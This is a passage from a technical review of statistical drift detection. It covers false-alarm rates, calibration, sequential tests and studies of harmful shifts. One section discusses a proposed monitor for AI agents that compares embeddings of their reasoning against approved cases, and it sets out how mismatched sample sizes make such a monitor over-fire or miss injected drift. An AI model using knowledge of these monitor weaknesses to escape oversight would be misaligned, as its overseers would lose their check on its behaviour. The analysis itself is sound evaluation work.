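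A detector that raises fewer false alarms than intended has less power to detect real changes. An operator willing to accept one false alarm every 1,000 records unknowingly has a detector tuned to one in 72,000, and will learn of real changes later than necessary.

False alarms still accumulate when successive tests share data, but more slowly than when the tests are independent. Ackerman and colleagues tested a growing sample of data with no drift 81 times, first at 20 records and then after each new record up to 100. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per test, about 23 per cent of the runs contained at least one false alarm, compared with the 98.4 per cent expected for 81 independent tests.

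Comparisons of windows with no records in common are still dependent if they share a reference. When the reference and current windows are the same size, half of the chance variation in each comparison comes from the reference. An unrepresentative reference can therefore set off the alarm week after week, so repeated alarms do not confirm that anything has changed.

Repeated users push the false-alarm rate up. If each user sends m requests, and ρ is the correlation between two requests from the same user in whether they fall into a given category, the variance of the category's share grows by the factor

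$$D=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Survey statisticians call this the design effect, D. Dividing the number of records by D gives the number of independent records that would carry as much information. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, shows that this number depends on the cut-off between categories. In a collection of documents, 1,000 records carried as much information as about 217 independent ones when the cut-off was at the median, and about 621 when it was at the 95th percentile. If both windows had that structure, a test that treated every record as independent and used a nominal 5 per cent threshold would produce false alarms in roughly 36 per cent of comparisons at the median and 12 per cent at the 95th percentile.

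Noonan also constructs a case in which the scores within a group are uncorrelated but the variance still rises by 44 per cent, because members of a group tend to land on the same side of the cut-off. So an operator has to measure the correlation in the quantity the alarm uses, after any sorting into bins.

Cycles cause a different problem because the distribution really does change. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (Laub, El Karoui and colleagues, 2020) examines a French insurer's call centre that received between 1,000 and 1,500 calls on most days and far fewer on Saturdays, when it opened only in the morning. Whether a day was a weekday or a Saturday explained nearly 97 per cent of the variance in daily calls. An alarm that compares Saturday with Friday will fire every week. Strictly speaking, it isn't a false alarm, but the shift is harmless if the system performs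 as well on Saturdays as on Fridays.

The usual remedy is to compare periods that cover the same parts of a cycle. A seven-day window, for example, always contains one full weekly cycle. An experiment in *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the proceedings of a symposium, compared live data only with training data from the same time of day, which brought the Wasserstein distance back down.

Yearly cycles require a longer history. *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (2026) simulated customers whose seasonal peak moved by four months over the course of the data. The false-event rate was 28.7 per cent when comparing adjacent periods and 0.23 per cent when comparing each period with the same one a year earlier. In another simulated setting, the year-on-year comparison found only 70 per cent of the real declines, against 86 per cent for adjacent periods. The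 year-on-year comparison also can't be used on a system that has run for only three months.

### Calibration on stable past data

An operator can set the threshold by simulation instead of a formula, as for bins with small counts. In this case, the operator draws both windows from a past period that they have reason to believe was stable. The simulated windows should have the same sizes as those in the live monitor.

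The sizes of the samples being compared strongly affect how often a drift alarm goes off when nothing has changed. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a monitor for AI agents, which are language-model systems that carry out tasks by calling other software. The monitor converts the reasoning text an agent writes before acting into a vector of 128 numbers, then measures the angle between the average vector of 500 approved cases and that of the latest 100 cases in production. A common way to calibrate such a monitor is to split the 500 approved cases into two halves and measure the angle between their averages. When the threshold was set this way for a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, about 90 per cent of the 100-case samples exceeded it even though nothing had changed.

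As with PSI, the average squared distance between two unchanged windows is proportional to 1/n + 1/m. This sum is 0.008 for the calibration, which compares two halves of 250, and 0.012 for the live test, which compares 500 with 100, so the live statistic is on average one and a half times as large. In a single dimension, this would raise the false-alarm rate only to about 11 per cent. Across 128 dimensions, the chance variations average out, so every unchanged window yields nearly the same distance, and by a rough calculation about 94 per cent of them exceed the threshold.

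The mismatch can also make the threshold too high. For agents with only 50 approved cases, comparing two halves of 25 is noisier than the live comparison. In the paper, the half-split threshold was 0.126, while the matched one was about 0.052, and one agent with deliberately injected drift got only the milder of two warnings.

With matched sizes, all ten unchanged agents in the simulation stayed within bounds and all seven with injected drift exceeded them. The monitor's performance is still less well supported than the diagnosis of the mismatch, because the vectors were synthetic, the drift was large, and all ten unchanged agents would pass about 55 per cent of the time at the false-alarm rates the paper set for its three risk tiers.

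*Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) adds two refinements for sliding windows. First, the simulated reference and current windows share no records, because shared records make the windows look too similar and the threshold too low. Second, the method simulates the sliding and uses a separate threshold for each test until the first window has been completely replaced. With a single threshold, false alarms cluster soon after the monitor starts and become rarer later.

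On synthetic data, two earlier methods missed the intended run length by roughly 20 to 25 per cent on average, and the new method missed it by about 1 per cent. Cobb and colleagues then tried the new method on tissue scans from three hospitals. They aimed for a run length of 5,000 scans and got 4,949. When the scans started coming from a fourth hospital, the alarm fired after 53 scans on average.

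Calibration carries over to live use only if the simulated windows vary as the real ones do. Drawing single records at random separates records from the same user or day, which removes the dependence that causes problems in live use. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that their threshold may be too optimistic for real traffic and suggest drawing whole blocks of time. An operator whose users return can likewise draw all of a user's records together. Blocks use up data quickly, though. A year of weekly windows yields 52 values of the statistic, only two or three of which lie above the 95 per cent point.

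### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

Some tests allow an operator to look after every record and stop at any time. Suppose that a system's normal error rate is 5 per cent, the operator wants to detect a rise to 10 per cent, and someone checks each answer. The operator starts with evidence of 1. An error is twice as likely under the higher rate, so each error multiplies the evidence by 0.10/0.05 = 2. Each success multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947. After t cases with k errors,

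$$E_t=2^k\times 0.947^{\,t-k}$$

and the alarm fires when this reaches 20. Five errors in a row from the start are enough, since they bring the evidence to 32. A hundred cases with five errors leave it at about 0.19.

The threshold stays at 20 however long the monitoring lasts. As long as the error rate is 5 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the evidence neither grows nor shrinks on average, whatever rule the operator uses for stopping. If more than 5 per cent of unchanged systems eventually reached 20, and the operator stopped each one at that moment, the average evidence would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The chance of a false alarm over a system's whole life is therefore at most 5 per cent.

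An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. An e-process, like the evidence here, is a running quantity that keeps this property at every stopping time.

The price is delay. If the error rate is 10 per cent from the start, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

$$0.10\ln 2+0.90\ln 0.947\approx 0.0207$$

per case. Reaching ln 20 ≈ 3.0 takes about 145 cases at that rate, some of them well before and others well after.

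A late change takes far longer to detect. During normal operation, the logarithm of the evidence falls by about 0.0167 per case, so after 1,000 normal cases the evidence is typically below one ten-millionth. If the error rate then doubled, the alarm would go off after about 950 more cases, assuming the evidence grew at its average rate.

The CUSUM procedure, which goes back to Page's work on industrial quality control in the 1950s, avoids this by never letting the evidence fall below 1. In exchange, the operator gives up the lifetime guarantee and gets a guaranteed run length between false alarms. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), this run length is at least as large as the threshold on the evidence. A threshold of 20 would guarantee only 20 cases between false alarms, so an operator would choose about 1,000, which makes the delay at average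 growth about 334 cases. Each further tenfold increase in the guaranteed run length adds about 111 cases to the delay. No procedure can do substantially better for long run lengths, because the shortest achievable delay is roughly the logarithm of the run length divided by the average growth per case.

The guarantee against false alarms depends on the baseline error rate. If the normal rate is 6 per cent and not 5, the average multiplier exceeds 1, and the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm rises from 5 to about 21 per cent. The guarantee also requires that the chance of an error in the next case be at most 5 per cent, whatever happened before. This condition fails when one user with an unusually hard problem sends ten versions of it. How quickly the alarm detects a real change depends on the alternative error rate chosen for the test. Here, the evidence shrinks on average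 when the true error rate is below about 7.2 per cent, so the alarm would probably not go off during a lasting rise from 5 to 7 per cent.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a probability of, say, 95 per cent that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95 per cent interval gives that assurance at only one sample size. For the average of measurements with a known spread, the confidence sequence in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) is about twice as wide as the ordinary interval at 1,000 records. An operator can track an error rate with a confidence sequence, without naming an alternative, and act when the whole interval lies above the tolerated level. Podkopaev and Ramdas apply this idea to harmful shifts.

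Shekhar and Ramdas also use confidence sequences to detect changes from an unknown baseline. In their simpler scheme, the alarm fires when the latest interval no longer overlaps an earlier one. This caps the lifetime probability of a false alarm at α, but a late change is slow to detect because the interval also includes the long normal history before it. Their main scheme builds a second sequence backwards from the newest record and fires when intervals from the two sequences do not overlap. It guarantees an average of at least 1/(2α) records before a false alarm, or 500 records for α = 0.001.

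Conformal martingales need no model of the data. The software gives each new record a p-value based on how unusual it is among the records so far. If the order of the records carries no information, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The software bets against an even spread, for instance by multiplying the evidence by 0.5/√p, which averages 1 for evenly spread p-values and equals 5 for a p-value of 0.01. A daily cycle breaks the assumption that order carries no information. The method also requires each record to be reduced to a single number first, as Cobb and Van Looveren note.

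To test many features at once, Dandapanthula and Ramdas combine running evidence of this kind with versions of Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg. At a 5 per cent level with six features, the basic Benjamini–Hochberg rule for e-values flags one feature if its evidence reaches 120, or two if both reach 60. The features may depend on one another, as long as the evidence for each remains valid when the operator uses all of them to decide when to stop.

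## Simulations and experiments with injected drift

In a simulation, researchers decide whether the distribution changes and by how much, so they know which alarms are false and which shifts went undetected. They can also check the formulas above on small windows, where the formulas are only approximate, and compare detectors that have no simple formula.

### PSI with a known shift

Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples for each of several window sizes and counted how often PSI reached 0.25, the suggested threshold for rebuilding a scorecard under Lewis's rule. All categories had equal shares in the reference window. In one set of runs nothing had changed, and in the other the true PSI was 0.1.

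| Current records | No shift, 5 categories | No shift, 10 categories | True PSI 0.1, 5 categories | True PSI 0.1, 10 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | almost never | almost never | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | almost never | almost never | 0.01% | 0.03% |

For ten categories without a shift, the chi-square distribution gives a false alarm rate of 19 per cent in windows of 50 records and 0.3 per cent in windows of 100. It somewhat understates the actual rate in small windows.

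At 50 records, most alarms come from chance, even when there is a shift. With ten categories, chance adds about 9/50 = 0.18 to the true PSI of 0.1, so the average sample PSI is about 0.28. An alarm is only 2.3 times as likely with the shift as without it. At 100 records, an alarm is 29 times as likely with the shift, but three-quarters of the shifted samples set off no alarm.

A true PSI of 0.1 is below 0.25, so a rule that calls for rebuilding at 0.25 should raise no alarm here. The alarms at 50 records are therefore the errors, although Potgieter and colleagues treat the near absence of alarms at 500 records as a failure of the rule. It is a failure only for a bank that wants to rebuild its model after a shift of this size, and such a bank needs a lower cut-off. With ten equal categories, for example, PSI is 0.1 when five of them grow from 10 to 13.1 per cent and the other five shrink to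 6.9.

### A test with a tolerance

Potgieter and colleagues propose the Population Resemblance Statistic (PRS) as an alternative to PSI. PRS is the chi-square statistic divided by n, the number of current records.

The bank first chooses its tolerance δ for a change in any category's share. It also chooses a multiplier M, so that Mδ is a change it would want to know about. The test then works out how large PRS is likely to be in the worst case at each limit. With an even number of categories, the worst case within the tolerance is that half of them grow by δ and half shrink by δ. If that happens, n times PRS approximately follows a non-central chi-square distribution, a version of the chi-square distribution moved to the right by the real change. The size of the move depends on

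$$\lambda=n\,\delta^2\sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{1}{q_j}$$

The upper cut-off is set so that PRS exceeds it in only 5 per cent of samples in this worst case. A result above it is red, and the bank rebuilds the model. The lower cut-off is set so that PRS falls below it in only 10 per cent of samples when every category has moved by Mδ. A result below it is green, and a result between the two cut-offs is amber, which calls for closer monitoring. Both error rates can be adjusted, and the authors' simulations reproduced them closely.

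The test can miss a shift more often than the 10 per cent figure suggests, because that figure applies when every category has moved. If only one of ten equal categories grows by Mδ and the other nine shrink slightly, the result is green in about 82 per cent of samples at the settings Potgieter and colleagues used for their bank examples. An operator worried about one dangerous category therefore can't rely on the overall result.

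The recommended tolerance also shrinks as the sample grows. It equals 0.7 times the standard error of the smallest category's share.

| Current records | Categories | Recommended tolerance (percentage points) | Unchanged samples marked amber or red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4.0 | about 45% |
| 500 | 10 | 0.94 | about 8% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.47 | about 8% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.15 | about 0.4% |

The last column can be calculated from the published cut-offs and the chi-square distribution. With five categories, nearly half of all unchanged samples would prompt closer monitoring.

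With this formula for δ, λ does not depend on the sample size. For ten equal categories it is 4.41 whether the bank has 500 customers or a million, so the cut-offs on the ordinary chi-square statistic are always 15.3 and 24.4. The procedure is in effect a significance test of "nothing has changed", with thresholds at p-values of about 8 and 0.4 per cent. Like other such tests, it is too sensitive in large samples, since a million customers would reduce the tolerance to 0.02 percentage points.

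A bank can avoid this by fixing the tolerance itself. The red cut-off on PRS is then a distance threshold with an allowance for chance in small windows. With ten equal categories and a tolerance of one percentage point, the cut-off is about 0.051 for 500 customers and 0.0145 for 10,000, and it approaches 0.01 as the sample grows.

### Verdicts on real bank portfolios

Potgieter and colleagues also applied their test to 20 anonymised snapshots of credit portfolios from a large South African financial services provider. They compared it with Lewis's cut-offs, the sample-size-dependent PSI cut-offs of Yurdakul and Naranjo, and a KS test adapted to categories. For the last two, they rated a p-value below 1 per cent as red and one above 10 per cent as green.

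| Rule | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, Lewis's cut-offs | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| PSI, cut-offs adjusted for sample size | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| PRS with recommended tolerance | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| KS test | 3 | 4 | 13 |

Lewis's cut-offs gave two red results, both for portfolios of 50 borrowers. Among the 14 larger snapshots, they gave none and PRS gave eight. Part of the gap between PRS and the adjusted PSI arises because PRS treats the reference as exact, while the adjusted cut-offs allow for chance variation in two windows of equal size. This makes the adjusted cut-offs twice as high as they would be with an exact reference.

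One of the eight red results was for a portfolio of 10,000 customers in 20 categories that each started with 5 per cent of the customers. The category that changed most ended with 5.72 per cent, and PSI was 0.0045. A change this small would rarely justify rebuilding a model.

The KS column probably overstates how sensitive the KS test is. In all 20 snapshots, the published category counts run from smallest to largest, which suggests that someone sorted them. The published p-values are consistent with that order. The KS statistic depends on the order of the categories, and sorting them by size makes the cumulative gap as large as the counts allow. In one snapshot of 10,000 customers, the KS p-value is below 0.1 per cent, while a chi-square test on the same counts gives about 16 per cent.

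Potgieter and colleagues conclude that PRS indicates discrepancy often enough in large samples. The snapshots can't establish that, because they contain no defaults and so don't show which of the 20 scorecards had become less accurate.

### Thirty days with fourteen features

Raj Shekhar Singh's *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* tests five detectors in conditions closer to daily monitoring. It uses about 30,000 records with 14 features from Adult Income, a public dataset drawn from the American census. In the runs without drift, each simulated day's batch was a random draw from the reference data, so any alarm was false. Singh repeated each 30-day run with five random seeds.

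The PSI detector used ten bins and a threshold of 0.2. The table compares the number of days on which it raised an alarm with the number expected from the chi-square distribution if any one of 14 independent features could trigger the alarm.

| Records per day | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 | Expected from the chi-square law |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 29.9 |
| 100 | 29 | 6.7 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
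| 200 | 1.6 | below 0.01 |
| 250 | 0.4 | practically none |

The general pattern is as expected, but batches of 100 or more records trigger far more alarms than chance alone should produce. Singh advises using PSI only with batches of more than about 200 records. That minimum depends on the cut-off, because by the chi-square law, halving the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the batch size needed for the same false-alarm rate.

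The rule for combining features doesn't explain the excess, because the expected numbers are already based on the most sensitive rule, under which one feature is enough. Singh does not state how many features had to cross the cut-off for a day to count. It can't have been half of them, a default at Evidently AI, because Singh's later runs shifted a single feature and PSI still fired.

Empty or nearly empty bins are a more likely cause. Some of these features can't be split into ten equal bins. About nine in ten people in the data were born in the United States, and a similar share had no capital gains, so most bin boundaries fall on the same value and the remaining bins hold very few people. If a bin holds 2 per cent of the reference, a batch of 100 will contain nobody from that bin 13 per cent of the time.

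Replacing the zero with 0.0001, as the open-source library rapidstats does by default, adds 0.105 to PSI, so two such empty bins are enough to cross a cut-off of 0.2. Singh lists Evidently among the libraries used, and older documentation from Evidently AI shows a binning function with an option to fill zeros that is on by default. But Singh does not say which library computed PSI, so this explanation is a conjecture.

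Another simulation, in *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator*, shows how often empty bins occur when software chooses the bins. It compares 1,000 values from a normal distribution with a second sample of 50, 100 or 1,000 values, drawn either from the same distribution or from one shifted by up to 2.5 standard deviations.

When a standard routine set the bin boundaries in *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator*, the software could calculate the population stability index (PSI) for only 4 of the 1,800 simulated pairs of samples. In all the others, some bin was empty in one of the two samples. The unstable population indicator avoids this problem by adding a small amount, which shrinks as the samples grow, to both samples' bin shares inside the logarithm. The indicator is still too high in small samples, and the paper advises against any common cut-off.

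### The KS test and the Bonferroni claim

Singh's KS detector, by contrast, raised fewer false alarms than expected. Across all ten batch sizes, from 50 to 500 records, it raised 11 in 1,500 simulated days, or 0.7 per cent. Fourteen independent features, each tested at 0.05, should have produced an alarm on about half of the days, or about 5 per cent of them with a Bonferroni correction.

Two properties of the set-up could explain this. Singh also used the Alibi Detect library, and Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.ks* lists Bonferroni as the default correction for its KS detector, so the "standard" version may already have included it. The usual KS formula is also too conservative for features with few distinct values, such as sex or marital status, which make up most of this data set. If only the two nearly continuous features, age and a survey weight, triggered alarms, each at the corrected rate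 of 0.36 per cent, there would be an alarm on about 0.7 per cent of days, which matches the result but doesn't prove the explanation.

Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms with some loss of sensitivity, but the published numbers support neither claim. The rows with and without the correction are identical at every batch size, and the table of detection rates has no corrected rows. The corrected threshold is also wrong, since 0.05/14 is 0.0036, not 0.007. Bonferroni does reduce power, as the calculation for multiple features shows, but this simulation provides no evidence of it.

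The paper also describes persistent fluctuations in the false alarms of the KS test and two other detectors. For the KS test, these fluctuations amount to between zero and two alarms in 150 days, too few to show any pattern.

### How often the detectors found a shift in age

In a second set of runs, Singh raised the ages in the data gradually over ten days, by up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 years in total, and left the other features alone. With 200 records a day, the detectors fired on the following shares of those ten days:

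| Detector | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS test | 30% | 68% | 86% | 90% |
| PSI above 0.2 | 40% | 66% | 74% | 84% |
| Least-squares density difference | 8% | 48% | 64% | 74% |
| Classifier, ROC AUC of 0.6 or more | 0% | 0% | 28% | 46% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(Least-squares density difference estimates the squared difference between the two distributions across all features together.)

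The shift reached its stated size only at the end of the ten days, so these percentages do not measure the power to detect a shift of that size. For a 20-year shift, the KS test's 90 per cent means it missed about one day of the ten. Its first alarm came after two days on average for a 20-year shift, and after more than seven for a 5-year shift.

Maximum mean discrepancy never fired in these runs, even when ages shifted by 20 years. Singh attributes this to the kernel's default settings. The underlying problem may be scale, because the method measures distances between whole records and the paper mentions no rescaling of the features. Survey weights in this data set differ by tens of thousands, so a 20-year difference in age hardly affects the distance. An operator who used this detector with its defaults would get almost no false alarms but would miss this shift.

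### A vendor's comparison on large samples

Evidently AI, which sells monitoring software, tested five drift measures in *Which test is the best?* (2022). The article presents the results mainly as plots, and the company describes it as practical rather than academic. The company took three numerical features from public data sets and added a fixed percentage of each feature's mean to all of its current values. It then compared the KS test, PSI, Kullback–Leibler divergence, Jensen–Shannon distance and Wasserstein distance divided by the standard deviation.

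With a shift of 0.5 per cent, the KS test fired when the samples had more than about 100,000 records, while PSI did not fire at any size up to a million. At 100,000 records, PSI crossed 0.1 only for shifts larger than 10 per cent. Jensen–Shannon distance was slightly more sensitive than PSI, and Wasserstein distance was between PSI and the KS test in sensitivity.

Theory gives the same order. For a normally distributed feature, one can estimate how many standard deviations all values must shift to set off each alarm.

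| Alarm | Smallest shift that sets it off |
|---|---|
| KS test at 0.05, 100,000 records in each window | 0.015 |
| KS test at 0.05, 1,000 records in each window | 0.15 |
| Wasserstein distance of 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.1 | 0.28 |
| PSI of 0.1 | 0.32 |
| PSI of 0.25 | 0.50 |

The ranking of the distance measures therefore depends on their thresholds. A PSI alarm set at 0.01 would fire at a shift of 0.10, like the Wasserstein alarm. The article recommends drawing a smaller sample before running a KS test on a large data set. This works, but it controls the size of a detectable shift only indirectly. An operator who knows which shifts matter can set a tolerance directly and keep all the data.

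Evidently AI also tested shifting only a fifth of the records, to imitate a change in one region or customer group. PSI and Jensen–Shannon distance could then fire only for very large shifts, such as a doubling of the values. Wasserstein distance averages the movement over all records, so the affected fifth must move by half a standard deviation before the overall distance reaches 0.1. This supports the article's advice to monitor important segments separately.

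The way the experiment creates drift can make the KS test look better than it is. If 40 per cent of records share the same value, adding a tiny constant to every record shifts them all at once and creates a gap of about 0.4 between the cumulative distributions. An upstream change of units or rounding could have this effect, but a gradual change in customers would not.

### Images with several kinds of shift

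*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting shifts in images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers added noise, rotated and enlarged images, removed examples of one class, or made small alterations designed to fool a classifier. They applied each kind of shift to a tenth, half or all of the images concerned.

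Since an image contains too many pixel values for simple tests, most methods first reduced it to a few numbers. The best method overall used the ten class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier. It then compared the windows with a KS test on each probability, using a Bonferroni correction. The table gives the share of runs in which this method fired, by strength of shift.

| Images in the current window | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts |
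|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Averages like these depend on which shifts the researchers included. With 10,000 images, the method detected slight rotations and similar changes in 93 per cent of runs but faint noise in only 10 per cent, although both count as small shifts. When the researchers removed images from one class, the method raised an alarm in 7 per cent of runs with 200 images and 70 per cent with 10,000. Its overall detection rate of 79 per cent at 10,000 images therefore does not predict its detection rate in any real system.

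### Shifts that nobody injected

Rabanser and colleagues also tested the original division of MNIST into training and test images, which researchers generally treat as random, and their detector flagged a shift. On inspection, the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while those in the test set were more open and centred. A separate test on the sixes gave a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion. The researchers judged the shift harmless after a rough check, in which they picked the images that looked most typical of the new data and compared the classifier's answers with the correct labels.

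The researchers reached the same conclusion on COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. When the reference data covered one half of the rotation and the current window covered the other, the detector correctly signaled drift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. When the researchers shuffled the angles, the detector did not signal drift.

The MNIST result matters when interpreting false-alarm rates from simulations. Singh's unchanged days are random draws from one fixed file, so they contain no weekends, repeat customers or software updates. A deployed system rarely has a period that stable, so its detector will also fire for real but harmless changes. The simulated rate does not include those alarms.

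Injected shifts are also often simpler than real ones. When Singh adds 20 years to everyone's age, a 20-year-old student becomes a 40-year-old student with the same marital status and working hours. If a real lender's customers were 20 years older, many other features would change with age, which could make the shift easier to detect. A real shift can also stay in a small group, and the vendor's segment test suggests that this would make it much harder to find. None of these simulations estimates how often either happens.

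The experiments with PSI, KS and the other measures on tables of customer data also did not include a prediction model whose errors the researchers could count. They can show that a detector finds a 20-year shift in age, but not whether anyone would have received a worse decision because of it. Evidently AI also ran its measures on six stretches of real data. The measures disagreed on several of them, and the company concluded that there was no correct answer to whether drift had occurred, because that depends on the task.

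## Theory and tests of whether a shift is harmful

Whether a shift does harm depends on how often the system errs on the records that have become more common, and a measure of the inputs alone can't show that. Suppose a model errs on 20 per cent of records from one group and on 2 per cent of all others. If the group grows from 10 to 20 per cent of inputs, the overall error rate rises from 3.8 to 5.6 per cent, but PSI over the two groups is only 0.08, which requires no action under Lewis's rule. If two groups instead have equal error rates and their shares move from 50/50 to 80/20, the model's accuracy doesn't change, but PSI is 0.42, well above the cut-off for rebuilding the model.

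| Change | PSI | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with 20% error grows from 10% to 20% of inputs | 0.08 | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Two groups with equal error move from 50/50 to 80/20 | 0.42 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Shares stay at 10/90, error in the larger group rises from 2% to 4% | 0 | 3.8% | 5.6% |

The third row is a concept shift, like the doubled default rate in the scorecard example, and does as much damage as the first.

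A significance threshold doesn't solve the problem. By the formula for equal windows, a test on the group shares has 80 per cent power with about 200 records per window in the first case and fewer than 40 in the second, so it needs the least data to detect the harmless shift. In the third case it fires in 5 per cent of comparisons however large the windows are, as it would if nothing had changed. To detect the rise in error directly, the operator needs about 2,200 labelled records per window, where a label is the correct answer for a record or a reviewer's verdict on an output. That is over ten times as many as the group-share test needs in the first case, but the same number is enough in the third.

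### A rare harm

Serious failures may be much rarer than this. Suppose that 1 output in 10,000 is normally harmful and the rate rises to 3 in 10,000. On a service that produces a million outputs a day, that means 200 more harmful outputs daily. Even if the operator knows which outputs are harmful and computes PSI on that outcome,

$$\mathrm{PSI}=0.0002\,\ln\frac{0.0003}{0.0001}-0.0002\,\ln\frac{0.9997}{0.9999}\approx 0.0002$$

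at any sample size, apart from sampling noise.

Simply counting harmful outputs works much better. Among 30,000 labelled outputs, the operator expects 3 harmful ones at the normal rate and 9 at the raised rate. An alarm set at seven or more fires about 3 per cent of the time at the normal rate and about 79 per cent of the time at the raised rate. The operator therefore needs about 30,000 labels to reach 80 per cent power with a false-alarm limit of 5 per cent. This assumes that harmful outputs occur independently and that the operator knows the normal rate. If the operator has to estimate that rate from a reference window of the same size, each window needs roughly 78,000 labels under the two-window formula.

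### What unlabelled data can and cannot replace

Few operators can label 30,000 outputs every time they want to check a system, so much of the research tries to get by with unlabelled data. In the first row of the table, this works. If the operator has old labels showing error rates of 20 and 2 per cent, and counts the groups in the current window, the new error rate follows without a single new label:

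$$0.20\times 20\%+0.80\times 2\%=5.6\%$$

The calculation assumes that each group's error rate has stayed the same, that the operator knows which groups matter, and that the old data contain enough examples of each. The operator can't use old labels to estimate the error rate for a kind of input that has never appeared.

In the third row, the same calculation gives 3.8 per cent, which is wrong. A better statistic won't help, because inputs and model outputs have the same distribution whether or not the error rate in the larger group has doubled. Any alarm that uses only those data is therefore equally likely to fire in either case, so its power equals its false-alarm rate, even with more unlabelled data.

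In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Solozobov, an independent researcher, checked this point on 1.37 million loans covering 11 years from Lending Club, an American lending platform. He monitored the features and the model's scores, prediction uncertainty and confidence. An artificial covariate shift raised feature PSI by up to 1.84 and score PSI by up to 0.92. When he changed only the relation between features and repayment, none of the measures changed in any window. This result was certain in advance because none of the measures uses the repayment labels, and he presents it as verifying a structural limit.

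Solozobov also ran a mixed scenario that altered the features in the same way as the covariate shift but also changed the labels. The monitors can't distinguish these two scenarios, though the damage to the model may differ greatly. This weakens his broader claim that a combination of such measures can reliably detect degradation, since the combination detects changes in the features. Against a fixed reference, natural drift alone pushed the combined severity score to its maximum in later windows, so the score could not register additional damage, though the separate PSI values still rose when he injected a shift.

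### Tracking errors with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, base the alarm on the model's loss, which can be any bounded measure of how wrong an output is, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The operator first states a tolerance ε for the rise in average loss. From labelled reference records, the software computes an upper confidence bound U on the normal loss. As labels for live records arrive, it updates a lower bound L<sub>t</sub> on the average loss since monitoring began, using a confidence sequence so that the bound stays valid under continuous checking. The alarm fires when

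$$L_t>U+\varepsilon$$

If each bound has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of ever being wrong, the alarm has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever firing while the average loss stays within tolerance. The 5 per cent limit applies whether the data has shifted harmlessly or not changed at all.

The guarantee makes the alarm cautious. Suppose the normal error rate is 3.8 per cent and the tolerance is one percentage point. With 1,000 labelled reference records, uncertainty about the normal rate puts U at about 5.0 per cent. The lower bound on the live error rate then has to pass 6.0 per cent, so a rise to 5.6 per cent would almost never set off the alarm, however long it lasted. With 10,000 reference records, the threshold falls to about 5.2 per cent, and by a rough calculation the alarm needs 45,000 live labels to detect the same rise. A small reference set therefore widens the tolerance beyond what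 the operator chose.

The average since monitoring began also responds slowly to late changes. If the error rate rises from 3.8 to 5.6 per cent after 100,000 normal records, the average exceeds the tolerance only after another 125,000. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising the alarm when any of them fires. As with CUSUM, this guarantees the operator a run length instead of a lifetime limit on false alarms.

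In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used a model that separates two overlapping classes and changed how common each class was. By their formula, the model misclassifies 12.7 per cent of records when the harder class makes up 25 per cent of the data. The error rate rises by more than the five percentage points they tolerate when that class reaches about 44 per cent, and falls below 9 per cent when the class shrinks to 10 per cent. The same kind of shift can be harmful, harmless or beneficial, depending on its size and direction.

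Other tests used image classifiers trained on clean pictures. The alterations to handwritten digits included blurring and a zigzag line across the image. With a tolerance of ten points, only moving the digit sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, though to the human eye it was arguably the mildest change. Of three strengths of fog added to photographs, only the strongest consistently harmed a classifier that returns a set of possible answers. Tuning the classifier to return larger sets reduced the damage, so a shift can be harmful to one model and harmless to another that sees the same images.

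The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but the labeled records must be independent and representative of live traffic, and their labels must be correct. For example, a bank that learns outcomes only for the loans it granted can track errors among those borrowers, but not among the applicants it wrongly turned away. Late labels delay the alarm but don't invalidate the guarantee.

Podkopaev and Ramdas criticise conformal martingales, the betting tests described earlier, because they detect departures from a stable order rather than increases in loss. In their simulation, the evidence stayed flat when a harmful shift was present from the first record, because the shifted records all resembled one another. When the same shift came after 100 normal records, the tests detected it in only a small fraction of runs. A slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one produced similar evidence,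 even though the researchers had chosen a score that reflects the model's errors.

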